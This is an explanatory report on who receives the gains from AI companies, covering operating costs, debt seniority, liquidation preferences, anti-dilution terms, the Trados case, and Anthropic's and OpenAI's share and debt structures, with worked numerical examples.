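# Who Receives the Gains from AI Companies: Liquidation Preferences, Debt, Profit Caps, Nonprofit Stakes and Public Funds

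## From revenue to owners: the order in which a company's money is paid out

A company that sells artificial intelligence uses its revenue to pay the firms that rent it computing power, its employees, its lenders, the tax authorities and, if anything remains, its shareholders. Law and private contracts settle most of that order in advance. As long as AI companies make losses or modest profits, the details matter mainly to their investors. If one of these companies became as profitable as its backers hope, the details would matter to nearly everyone, because agreements made years earlier, when nobody knew how large the sums would be, would determine who receives a good part of the world's new wealth. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had a market value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to figures in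 ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The contracts now in force set out how much of a very large gain each recipient would get and who decides. These claims may not be secure, because companies renegotiate contracts and legislatures change laws. Some politicians want a different arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports that US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies. He did so on the day in June 2026 when Anthropic filed its first, confidential papers for the share sale.

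### One dollar of revenue

Suppose a profitable AI company receives one dollar from a customer. It spends fifty cents on computing (data centre rent, chips and electricity) and twenty on staff and other operating costs, which leaves thirty cents of operating profit. It then pays five cents in interest to lenders and a fifth of the remaining twenty-five, another five cents, in tax on profits. (The government also taxes wages and shareholders' gains.) The remaining twenty cents are net profit. In a loose sense they belong to the shareholders, but the directors decide whether the company pays them out or keeps them to buy more chips.

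Anthropic did not yet have an operating profit to share in the first half of 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about 55 cents per dollar of revenue, and its other operating costs added 49 cents, for a total of $1.04. The ratio was nearly the same over the first nine months, when expenses were $34.5 billion and revenue was $33.2 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

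A company can report a loss of that kind without running short of cash. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, even after investment in equipment. Part of the gap between the loss and the cash surplus comes from paying employees in shares, which counts as an expense even though no money leaves the company. The other owners bear that cost because they end up with a smaller percentage of the company.

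The headline loss for those six months was much bigger, $80.7 billion, but most of it did not come from running the business. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares the noteholders could receive, and accounting rules treat that rise as an expense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as effectively converted already. The loss is therefore roughly a measure of how much richer the noteholders had become.

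Suppliers probably deserve more attention in arguments about AI profits, because they are paid early and some are paid whether or not the company uses what they supply. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is about twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of that year. Some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), though it can get out of some others. Computing power costs more on short contracts, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic mainly blamed that expense for its third-quarter operating loss. So when computing is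 scarce, some of the gain from AI goes to whoever controls the data centres before the AI company makes any profit.

A supplier can also be an owner, as Microsoft is of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts made public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors estimates that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Because Microsoft also holds a large stake in OpenAI, it is paid now for its computers and may profit later from its shares. Not all of what it receives for the computers is gain, since it has to pay for chips, electricity and staff.

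### The part that customers keep

All of this concerns money that reached the company in the first place, and much of the benefit of a useful product never does. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $1,000 for a piece of analysis, the AI company charges $50, and running the model costs $30. The work creates $970 of value over its cost. The company captures $20 of that and the law firm keeps $950. If a rival forces the price down to $40, the total is still $970, but $10 has moved from the company's owners to the customer. (The law firm may have to pass some of it on to its own clients, for the same reason.)

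Something like this is already happening. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models, together with contractual discounts, had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. Nolan suggested that competitors' price cuts may be behind this. The figure gives a rough idea of the amount involved, though owners may have lost less because newer models may also cost less to run.

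Agreements among investors divide only the part of an AI system's value that the company captures. A system could do enormous good and still earn its maker only ordinary profits if several other companies offer something equally good. With no close rival, the company could keep its prices high and capture much more of the value.

### Debts, shares and votes

A lender has a right to fixed payments on fixed dates. A shareholder has no such right, and owns a fraction of whatever is there once the company has met its debts. If the whole business is worth V and it owes D to lenders and other creditors, then the equity value E, the amount there for all shareholders together, is

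E = V − D, or zero if D is larger than V.

Shareholders do not have to make up a shortfall, so they can lose only what they put in. E has no upper limit.

The two main kinds of shares are common stock and preferred stock. Common stock is a residual claim, meaning a right to whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. Preferred stock ranks ahead of common stock, both for dividends and when a company closes and sells its assets. But it is not debt, as the University of Miami School of Law explains, so it ranks behind lenders. Textbook preferred stock pays a fixed dividend and has no voting rights. The preferred stock that investors buy in private technology companies usually does have voting rights, and its holders can exchange it for common stock if the company does well.

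Lawyers call the order of these claims seniority. According to FINRA, which oversees US brokers, a bankrupt company pays lenders with collateral first, then lenders without it, then holders of subordinated debt (who agreed beforehand to wait), then preferred stockholders, and finally common stockholders. In principle, each group must be paid in full before the next receives anything. Seniority matters little in a healthy company, which pays its bills as they fall due. A data-centre firm may be paid first in daily business, because it can switch off the service, but still have to wait with the unsecured lenders if the AI company collapses.

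Ownership percentages can also change. When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller fraction of the whole, which investors call dilution. A founder with 20 of 100 shares owns 20 per cent. If the company sells 25 new shares, the founder has 20 of 125, or 16 per cent. If the new shares are sold at a fair price, the founder loses no money at the time of the sale. A company worth $1 billion sells them for $250 million and is then worth $1.25 billion, so the founder's 16 per cent is worth $200 million, the same as before. But if the company is later worth $100 billion, the founder has $16 billion instead of $20 billion, though the company might never have reached that value without the new money.

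The US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Stocks* lists votes, dividends and a rising price together as reasons to own shares. Lawyers can separate these benefits. A cash-flow right is a right to receive money from the company. A control right is a right to choose directors or approve decisions, and it may come with no right to money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes one class of stock with just over half the votes on general matters and no economic rights, and another with the same economic rights as ordinary shares and almost no vote. People who hold votes without economic rights can still affect who receives the gains, because they help choose the directors who decide whether to pay a dividend, cut prices or sell the company.

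### How owners get their money

A company can give its shareholders cash by paying a dividend, which is an equal amount per share to every shareholder, or by buying back some of its own shares, which leaves those who keep theirs with a larger percentage of the company. Shareholders cannot normally insist on either. FINRA's *Stocks* explains that companies do not have to pay dividends and can cut or stop them. Fast-growing companies seldom pay any. Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic filing includes the heading "There Will Be No Dividends".

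A shareholder who does not want to wait for a payout can sell to another investor. The buyer pays the shareholder, so the company's bank balance does not change. Anthropic's filing provided for sales of both new shares by the company and old shares by existing holders, and Anthropic told buyers that it would receive none of the money from the holders' sales.

The remaining possibility is that someone buys the whole company, or that it shuts down and sells its assets. The claimants then have to divide a single sum of money. Seniority and the special terms of preferred stock have most of their effect in these cases.

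Owners may grow rich long before a company pays out any profit, because they can sell their shares. A share's price is buyers' guess about the value of all its future payments. Suppose buyers expect a share to pay $5 a year for ever and want a return of 10 per cent a year. They will pay $50 for it, since $5 is 10 per cent of $50. If news leads them to expect $10 a year instead, the price rises to $100 at once, so the holder's share doubles in value before the company has paid out anything.

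Anthropic's first day of trading was a large example of this. The shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, which added half a trillion dollars to the company's value, ABC News reported. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced an operating loss for its latest quarter. Only shareholders who sold at the opening price received the full gain in cash, and for the others it was an estimate of what their shares were worth. By the close of trading, at $97.17, half of the gain had gone.

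### Windfalls, and why the size of the outcome matters

A windfall here means gains far beyond the return investors needed to fund the company, given the risk of failure. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company they think has a one-in-five chance of success, would get nothing back if it failed, and want to double their money on average. Success must then bring them $10 billion × 2 ÷ 0.2, or $100 billion. That tenfold return is only what they needed to invest, though it may look like a windfall afterwards. If success brings them $1 trillion, around $900 billion of it is windfall.

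A company's accounts don't separate the two, and the odds of success are a matter of opinion. Investors will tend to remember success as less likely than critics do. Who receives the windfall also depends on when they bought. Somebody who bought Anthropic shares at $97 paid a price that already reflected huge future profits. If those profits arrive on schedule, that buyer earns an ordinary return, and the windfall goes to people who held the shares earlier, some of whom may have sold by then. A tax that begins only when the company's profits appear would miss those sellers.

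The split also depends on how much money there is. The example below uses three possible values for an invented company that owes $10 billion in ordinary loans and unpaid bills.

| Value of the whole company | Creditors receive | Equity value | Creditors' part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $6 billion | $0 | 100% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion | 10% |
| $3 trillion | $10 billion | $2.99 trillion | 0.3% |

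At $6 billion, the debt contracts determine how all the money is divided. The creditors as a group recover 60 cents on the dollar, and a founder with a third of the shares and most of the votes gets nothing. At $100 billion, the creditors are repaid in full and would receive no more if the total were higher. The shareholders may still disagree over how to divide the remaining $90 billion, because the preferred holders' prior claim can be a substantial share of it if they invested a large part of that sum.

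At a value of $3 trillion, a prior claim of a few tens of billions hardly changes what shareholders receive. Their shares of the money depend on what percentage each owns and on terms that had no effect in the smaller cases, such as a cap on what an investor may receive, or a charity's right to extra shares once the company passes a certain value. One per cent of the equity is now worth about $30 billion, so a clause that nobody argued over in an early funding round can shift more money than all of the company's debts combined.

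## Preferred stock and liquidation preferences

Venture investors, who fund private companies in return for shares, usually buy convertible preferred stock rather than the common stock that founders and employees hold. Unless they convert their shares to common stock, they can take a fixed sum, called the liquidation preference, before common stockholders receive anything. This sum usually equals what they invested, which lawyers call a 1x preference. A 2x preference entitles them to twice that amount.

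A company's certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out the rights of each class of shares, normally counts a merger or a sale of the whole business as a liquidation, so the preference applies then as well as when the company closes. In a flotation, when a company first sells shares to the public, the preferred stock normally turns into common stock, which ends the preference.

### The basic payoff

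Most preferred stock today is non-participating, which means that its holders must choose between the preference and a percentage of the whole. Call the preference L, the equity value E, and the fraction of all shares that the investors would own after conversion s. They receive

max(min(L, E), sE).

Preferred stockholders receive min(L, E) if they keep the preference, since they cannot receive more than E. If they convert to common stock, they receive sE. Common stockholders receive the rest.

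Suppose investors put $60 billion into an AI company for 30 per cent of it, with a 1x preference. If the company is sold when its equity is worth $30 billion, the investors take all of it. At $100 billion, they keep the preference, which pays $60 billion, because converting to common stock would pay only $30 billion. The common stockholders get the remaining $40 billion. At $200 billion, both choices pay the investors $60 billion. At $2 trillion, they convert and take $600 billion.

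The investors convert if the company's value when it is sold, E, is more than L/s, and keep the preference if it is less. With a 1x preference, L/s is the valuation at which they bought. Paying $60 billion for 30 per cent, for example, values the whole company at $200 billion.

The preference makes the biggest difference when the company is worth $60 billion. Investors then take the full $60 billion, whereas if everyone held common stock they would take 30 per cent, or $18 billion. The preference therefore moves $42 billion from the common stockholders to the investors. The difference shrinks as the company's value rises above $60 billion, and at $200 billion it is gone. In a windfall, the preference has no effect, but the size of the investors' stake still matters. At $2 trillion, investors who had bargained for 33 per cent instead of 30 would get another $60 billion.

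### Participating stock

Holders of participating preferred stock take their preference first and then also share in what remains, as if they had converted. When E is larger than L, they receive L + s(E − L). At $2 trillion, the investors in the example would take $60 billion plus 30 per cent of the remaining $1,940 billion, for a total of $642 billion.

| Equity value | Investors, non-participating | Investors, participating | Extra from participation |
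|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $60 billion | $72 billion | $12 billion |
| $200 billion | $60 billion | $102 billion | $42 billion |
| $2 trillion | $600 billion | $642 billion | $42 billion |

Investors gain the same extra $42 billion whatever the equity value, E. They take $60 billion off the top, but 30 per cent of that would have been theirs after conversion anyway, so they gain the other 70 per cent. In general the gain is (1 − s)L, where s is the investors' share after conversion and L is the amount they take off the top. The $42 billion is 21 per cent of the equity at $200 billion and 2.1 per cent at $2 trillion.

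Some contracts also cap participation at a multiple of the investment. With a 3x cap, the investors receive at most $180 billion in total unless they convert, which pays more once the company is worth over $600 billion. In a windfall they would convert, so participation would gain them nothing.

### Several rounds of investors

A company that raises money every year or two ends up with many series of preferred stock, usually named by letter, each with its own price and preference. Suppose early investors put in $20 billion of the $60 billion, later investors put in the other $40 billion, and the company is sold for $30 billion. If the series rank equally, all the investors recover half their money, so the early ones get $10 billion and the later ones $20 billion. If the later series is senior, its holders take the whole $30 billion.

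When a sale doesn't raise enough to cover every liquidation preference, seniority among the series of preferred stock affects how investors divide the proceeds. Common stockholders get nothing whether or not some series are senior. In a windfall, seniority has no effect because every series converts to common stock.

Different series convert at different share prices. An investor who paid $10 a share converts once a common share is worth more than $10, while one who paid $500 waits until it is worth more than $500. At a price in between, the early investors may therefore effectively be common stockholders, like the employees, while the latest investors are still paid before all of them.

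### Terms that raise the preference

A higher multiple raises the company value at which investors convert. With a 3x preference, the investors in the example could take $180 billion first and would not convert until the company was worth $600 billion. At $2 trillion they would still convert and take $600 billion, and only a multiple above ten would change that amount. If the stock was also participating, the 3x preference would give them an extra $126 billion.

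In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised one group of investors twice their money back (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017, *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*). That promise would have mattered a good deal if the company had been sold cheaply the next year, but for anyone who kept the shares until SpaceX became one of the world's most valuable companies, the number of shares mattered far more.

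Cumulative dividends can also raise a preference, because the company adds each unpaid dividend to the amount investors may take first. At 8 per cent a year without compounding, a $60 billion preference grows to $108 billion in ten years, and the conversion point rises from $200 billion to $360 billion. This hurts common stockholders if the company grows slowly, but it would still not affect the split at $2 trillion.

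### Terms that change the percentages

Other terms give investors extra shares when the company does badly. Investors keep those shares if the company recovers, so these terms can affect how a later windfall is divided.

One such term protects investors when a company goes public. In 2014 the payments company Square sold preferred shares for $15.46 each and promised the buyers at least $18.56 worth of common stock per share if it went public. It did so a year later at $9 a share. Gornall and Strebulaev report that Square had to give these investors extra shares to make up the difference, which works out at about 2.06 common shares for each preferred share. Their 9.7 million preferred shares therefore became about 20 million common shares. The extra 10 million or so were between 2 and 3 per cent of the company, and would give the investors the same fraction of any later gain.

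Investors may also have a veto. Preferred stock usually converts automatically into common stock at a flotation if the price is high enough. If it isn't, the holders can sometimes refuse to convert. Some investors in Wish, an online shop, had the right to keep their preference in a flotation unless the flotation gave them a 150 per cent return. An investor with such a right can ask for more shares in exchange for consent.

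Anti-dilution terms do something similar when a private company sells new shares at a lower price than before. They reduce the conversion price, which is the price used to work out how many common shares each preferred share becomes. An investor who paid $200 gets one common share at a conversion price of $200 and two at $100. Under a full ratchet, the conversion price falls all the way to the new price, however few shares the company sells. The much more common weighted-average method takes the size of the sale into account:

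new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) / (A + C).

Here A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number the company actually issues.

Suppose the investors paid $60 billion for 300 million of the company's 1,000 million shares, or $200 each. The company then gets into trouble and raises $10 billion by selling 100 million new shares at $100. At the old price, it would have needed to sell only 50 million shares to raise that amount. The weighted-average conversion price is therefore $200 × 1,050/1,100, or about $191. The last column below shows what the original investors would receive if the company recovered and reached $2 trillion.

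| Protection | Original investors' shares after conversion | Percentage | Their part of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 million of 1,100 million | 27.3% | $545 billion |
| Weighted average | 314 million of 1,114 million | 28.2% | $564 billion |
| Full ratchet | 600 million of 1,400 million | 42.9% | $857 billion |

The full ratchet moves $312 billion, more than seven times as much as participation did. This is an exception to the idea that investors' protections stop mattering once a company does well, but it is an unusual case because the company has to halve in price and then succeed enormously.

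### Selling too early: the Trados case

A preference can also prevent a windfall. Suppose the company in the example receives an offer to buy it for $60 billion. If it declines, it has an 8 per cent chance of becoming worth $2 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, which makes it worth $160 billion on average. The investors would still prefer to sell, because they would get $60 billion from the sale and only $48 billion on average from carrying on (8 per cent of $600 billion). The common stockholders would get nothing from the sale and $112 billion on average from carrying on.

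Both sides could in principle do better by renegotiating. The founders might offer the investors more shares in return for turning down the sale, which would again change the percentages. If they can't agree, the result depends on who controls the board.

The best-known court case about this conflict involved Trados, a maker of translation software. Trados took venture capital in 2000, and its investors placed representatives on the board. Sales grew but disappointed the investors. In 2005 another company, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million, and the merger counted as a liquidation. The preferred stockholders had a preference of $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for the common stockholders. But the board had adopted a bonus plan to reward managers for selling the company, and under it the managers received the first $7.8 million. The preferred stockholders received $52.2 million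 and the common stockholders received nothing.

A common stockholder sued in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated. The judge found in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013) that six of the seven directors had a conflict of interest or lacked independence. Three of the six worked for venture funds with a claim to the preference, and two were managers who gained personally from the sale. The chief executive alone received $2.34 million from the bonus plan. Because of these conflicts, the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, Delaware's strictest test.

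The directors won anyway, because although Laster decided that they had not followed a fair process and had failed to consider the common stockholders, he also decided that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. He accepted an expert's valuation of Trados as an independent business at $51.9 million, which was less than the preference even though it used optimistic forecasts. The preference was also growing, because the preferred stock carried an 8 per cent cumulative dividend, so Trados would have had to grow faster than that before common stockholders received any money.

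*Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) describes this pattern as familiar in sales of venture-backed companies. But investors in a promising AI company would take a legal risk if they did the same. Laster held that directors should maximise value for the common stockholders, as long as they respect the preferred stockholders' contracts. The Trados directors escaped liability because the common stock had no realistic prospect of being worth anything. If a company had even an 8 per cent chance of reaching $2 trillion, its common stock would be worth a great deal, and directors with a conflict of interest would probably struggle to defend a sale that paid common stockholders nothing.

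### Reported valuations

Preferences also distort the company valuations that newspapers print. When a private company raises money, reporters usually multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. For Square in 2014, that meant $15.46 × 388 million, or $6 billion. This calculation treats an employee's common share as worth the same as a new investor's preferred share, although only the investor had a claim to get their money back and a guarantee if the company went public.

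Gornall and Strebulaev tried to correct this for 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They reconstructed each company's share classes from its legal filings. They then assumed that the newest shares, with all their protections, were fairly priced, and used option pricing to calculate what the company and its other share classes would be worth. The method suits convertible stock, which resembles a loan with an option to switch to common stock.

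Reported valuations were on average 48 per cent above the modelled values, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100 per cent. Common stock was overvalued by 56 per cent. At their modelled values, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. The newest investors had guaranteed returns in an IPO at 15 per cent of the companies, the right to veto low-priced IPOs at 24 per cent, and the right to be paid before all other investors at 30 per cent.

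These results depend on a model and its assumptions about how much a company's value may vary and how long it will take to be sold or go public. Square's public offering provides a partial check. The model valued Square at $2.2 billion after its 2014 funding round, and the company went public at $2.66 billion, not counting the money raised in the offering (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). The model's estimate was much closer to that value than the $6 billion figure was, but this is only one company, and a year passed between the round and the offering.

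The overvaluation comes mainly from poor and middling outcomes, where a preferred share pays more than a common one. Square's newest preferred shares paid the same as common stock if the company did well. So an employee who expects a huge success can reasonably treat the two as equal in that outcome, but may greatly overestimate what common shares are worth today. In Gornall and Strebulaev's example, Square employees had options to buy common stock at $9.11. Subtracting that from the investors' price of $15.46 gives a value of about $6.34 per option, while the model's estimate was $2.85.

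### Terms in current deals

Nearly all US venture deals now use the mild form of preference, which is 1x and non-participating. Cooley GO's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) covers 162 financings that the law firm Cooley handled that quarter. Of these, 97.5 per cent had a 1x preference and 98.1 per cent used non-participating stock.

Other law firms, counting their own deals, find much the same. Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) reports that preferred stock was non-participating in 97 per cent of deals in the first half of 2026. In financings after the earliest stages, new investors ranked ahead of older ones in 16 per cent of deals and equally with them in 84 per cent. Full ratchets appeared in 1 per cent of deals. WilmerHale's *2026 Venture Capital Report* (2026) found no preferences above 1x in the first rounds the firm handled in 2025. Such preferences appeared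 in 5 per cent of later rounds and ranged from 1.5x to 2x. The report found participating stock more often, in 11 per cent of later rounds.

These terms reflect a market in which investors compete to get into good companies. When money is scarce, companies have to accept harsher terms. In 2022, 36 per cent of Wilson Sonsini's deals at a reduced price had participating stock without a cap, and 64 per cent gave the new investors seniority, though the number of such deals was probably small. An AI company raising tens of billions after a crash might well accept terms that look unusual today.

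Investors can also lose their protection under a "pay-to-play" term. Those who do not buy their share of a later round give up certain rights, and their preferred stock often becomes common stock. Cooley found such terms in 11.1 per cent of deals, the highest share since its reports began in 2014. So even in a strong market, some companies are worried enough about the next round to penalise investors who skip it.

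### Anthropic and OpenAI

Before Anthropic went public, its preferred stock had standard terms. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists the same terms for every series from C to H. Each had a 1x preference, ranked equally with the others, was non-participating, and converted into common stock one for one. The 6 per cent dividend was non-cumulative, so unpaid dividends did not add to the preference. Forge puts the total raised at $118.15 billion, and investors could have taken roughly that amount before common stockholders received anything.

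Investors paid very different prices. Those in the C round of May 2023 paid $11.23 a share, while most of the money in the H round three years later came in at $589.01. Some H shares cost as little as $20.93, probably because they came from convertible notes with terms fixed earlier. One group of C shares that had cost $296 million was worth about $15.5 billion at the May 2026 price, so the liquidation preference had long since stopped mattering to those investors.

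The preference still mattered to the newest investors. If someone had bought Anthropic in the summer of 2026 for $500 billion, about half its reported valuation of $965 billion, investors who had paid $589.01 a share would have kept their preference and taken back about $59.5 billion. Everyone else would have converted and received about $287 a share, about 6 per cent less than the $305 an equal division would have given them. In a sale at $2 trillion, the preference would have cost the other owners nothing.

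The flotation in November 2026 seems to have removed even that. The cover of Anthropic's filing describes five classes of common stock and no preferred stock, which is consistent with all preferred shares having converted, as they usually do when a company goes public. Some of the large investors held preferred stock without votes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Amazon's was worth $32 billion on paper in the spring, and that Amazon also held a larger sum in convertible notes. Such holdings presumably became Anthropic's non-voting common stock, since that class is mainly for "strategic business partners".

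These investors lost very little by converting. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above its valuation in the H round, so even the latest buyers were better off with a share of the company than with their money back. They did give up protection against a later collapse. If Anthropic were sold at a low price in 2030, a fund that had invested billions in 2026 would rank equally with an employee who held a few hundred shares.

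OpenAI gave its owners a single kind of stock while it was still private. In October 2025, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had completed a recapitalization, exchanging its owners' old claims for new ones. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders "now own the same type of traditional stock" and share in any rise in value in proportion to their holdings. OpenAI had argued earlier, in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, that investors would insist on conventional equity if they were to provide as much money as it needed.

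If everyone holds the same stock on the same terms, nobody has a prior claim and each owner receives sE at every value. Investors with 30 per cent of a company sold for $30 billion would get $9 billion, whereas a preference like the one in the example would have given them the full $30 billion. In a windfall the lack of a preference makes no difference, but the recapitalization still mattered there because it replaced an arrangement that had capped investors' returns. OpenAI's description applies to the stock its owners held when the exchange closed. A company with one kind of stock can still create preferred shares later if it needs money and new investors insist on them.

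## Lenders, suppliers and revenue-sharing partners

Shareholders of every class rank behind the company's creditors. At a leading AI company, these are banks, chip makers, cloud companies and sometimes a partner with a right to part of the revenue. Some can collect only a fixed sum, so they would not share in a windfall. Others have contracts that pay them more as the company grows. Broadcom and Microsoft have claims of both kinds.

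### What a lender can receive

If a company owes D and the whole business is worth V, its lenders together receive

min(D, V).

Once V is larger than D, their part of the total is D/V, which halves each time the company doubles in value.

Lenders charge interest partly because they can lose money if a borrower fails but don't earn more if it does very well. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 9 per cent gets $109 if the borrower repays in full. If there is a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, the lender gets about $103.50 on average, so more than half of the interest covers expected losses.

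A secured lender can have particular assets, called collateral, sold if the borrower doesn't pay. Suppose an AI company collapses owing $30 billion to a bank, with its chips as collateral, and $40 billion to unsecured creditors such as bondholders and suppliers. The chips sell for $20 billion and everything else for another $20 billion. The bank takes the money from the chips and becomes an unsecured creditor for the $10 billion it is still owed. Unsecured claims now total $50 billion, and the remaining $20 billion covers 40 cents on the dollar. The bank recovers $24 billion in total, or 80 per cent of its loan, and the other creditors recover $16 billion.

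Shareholders get nothing in this example, and in the United States the absolute priority rule protects that result. If a group of unsecured creditors votes against a plan to reorganise a bankrupt company, the court can normally impose the plan only if it pays them in full or gives nothing to anyone who ranks below them. Creditors can waive this protection, and sometimes leave shareholders a little in return for a quick settlement. The rule also limits creditors, who cannot demand more than they are owed, however valuable the company turns out to be.

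### Chips that belong to a separate company

A separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, owes much of the debt that finances Anthropic's computing. It borrows money to buy chips, rents them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders.

In 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle of this kind to buy tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google developed with Broadcom. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the reported layers as $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes, with Broadcom supporting the senior layers. The parties reportedly meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Counting only Anthropic's own borrowing therefore underestimates how much it has promised to pay before its shareholders receive anything.

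The layers determine who loses money if Anthropic stops paying rent. Suppose the vehicle still owes the full $35.5 billion and can raise only $20 billion by selling the chips. Without outside help, the A noteholders would lose $11 billion and the B noteholders would lose everything. Broadcom's promise would shift much of the A noteholders' loss to Broadcom. According to Semafor, the $31 billion with this backing was to pay interest of 4.75 to 5 per cent, close to Broadcom's own borrowing costs, even though Anthropic had no credit rating.

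Broadcom guarantees a customer's rent over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion, according to its filing for the quarter to May 2026. The exposure rises as the chips go into service and falls as the customer pays. After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold. The filing doesn't name the customer, but capefearadvisors links the guarantee to Anthropic's vehicle.

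A second vehicle followed in October, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the collateral. Blackstone has committed to second-lien debt, which has a claim on what is left. Broadcom again supports an amount equal to the first-lien debt.

The same firms have several roles in these deals. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, while Broadcom designs the chips and guarantees debt. A firm in two roles may accept a poor return in one because it expects a good return in the other. The vehicle's ordinary lenders have no second role, so the senior noteholders would still collect their 5 per cent if Anthropic became worth $10 trillion.

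### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms of the contract, which Anthropic published with its stock market filing. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for chips. Anthropic cannot draw the loan in cash or use it for anything else.

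The interest rate is 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash as it falls due. Every quarter the interest is instead added to the principal, so that later interest is charged on a larger sum. If Anthropic drew the whole $42 billion at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe

$42 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 = about $65.5 billion.

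That is an upper figure for five years at the normal rate, because the notes cover rent that falls due each quarter and the debt would build up gradually. Drawing $2.1 billion at the end of each quarter would produce a debt of about $52 billion after five years. At 13 per cent, $42 billion drawn at the start would become almost $80 billion.

A debt like this grows by about 9.3 per cent a year, so its share of the company's value rises if that value grows more slowly and falls if it grows faster.

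The notes may not remain debt, however. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story, reports that they could be converted into Anthropic shares. Broadcom could also bring in a financing partner. Ignoring other debts, the holder of a convertible note receives

max(min(D, V), cV),

where c is the fraction of the company that the holder would own after converting. This is the same choice that an investor with non-participating preferred stock has, except that the noteholder stands ahead of all the shareholders until it converts.

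Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in its published financing agreements, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company Broadcom might get. The table assumes a debt of $65.5 billion and, for illustration, a right to convert it into 5 per cent of the company.

| Value of the company | Ordinary notes | Notes convertible into 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
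| $500 billion | $65.5 billion | $65.5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $65.5 billion | $100 billion |
| $5 trillion | $65.5 billion | $250 billion |

The holder would convert once the company was worth more than $1.31 trillion. At $5 trillion, the conversion right would be worth nearly three times as much as the debt.

Broadcom also has some protection against a bad outcome, because Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. The $42 billion would cover about a third of the rent on a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease. KSL reports that Anthropic warned certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and also limit its use of the Broadcom notes to pay them.

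Anthropic said in its prospectus that it did not expect to issue any of these notes before going public. The $42 billion was then a promise to lend, and Anthropic owed nothing under it.

### Why a rising share price produced huge losses

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss in the first half of 2026 came from the rising value of convertible notes it had sold earlier.

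For example, a company with 980 million shares might borrow $1 billion and let the lender convert the loan into 20 million shares, at $50 a share. If the share price then rises to $400, the lender's right to those shares is worth $8 billion. If the company carries the loan in its accounts at current value, it has to record a debt of $8 billion instead of $1 billion and count the $7 billion increase as a loss. When the lender converts, the company settles the debt by issuing the 20 million shares and pays no cash.

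If the share price had fallen back, the company would have reported a gain. But the loss reflects a real transfer from the other shareholders to the lender, which paid $1 billion for 2 per cent of a company now worth $400 billion. At the new price, the other shareholders could have raised the same amount by giving up 0.25 per cent.

By this measure, Anthropic's noteholders, including Amazon, gained more than four times the company's revenue over the same six months. The pattern continued in the third quarter, when Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, as EconoTimes noted, but an operating loss of only $567 million. These charges end once the notes convert into shares, though new convertible notes could lead to more.

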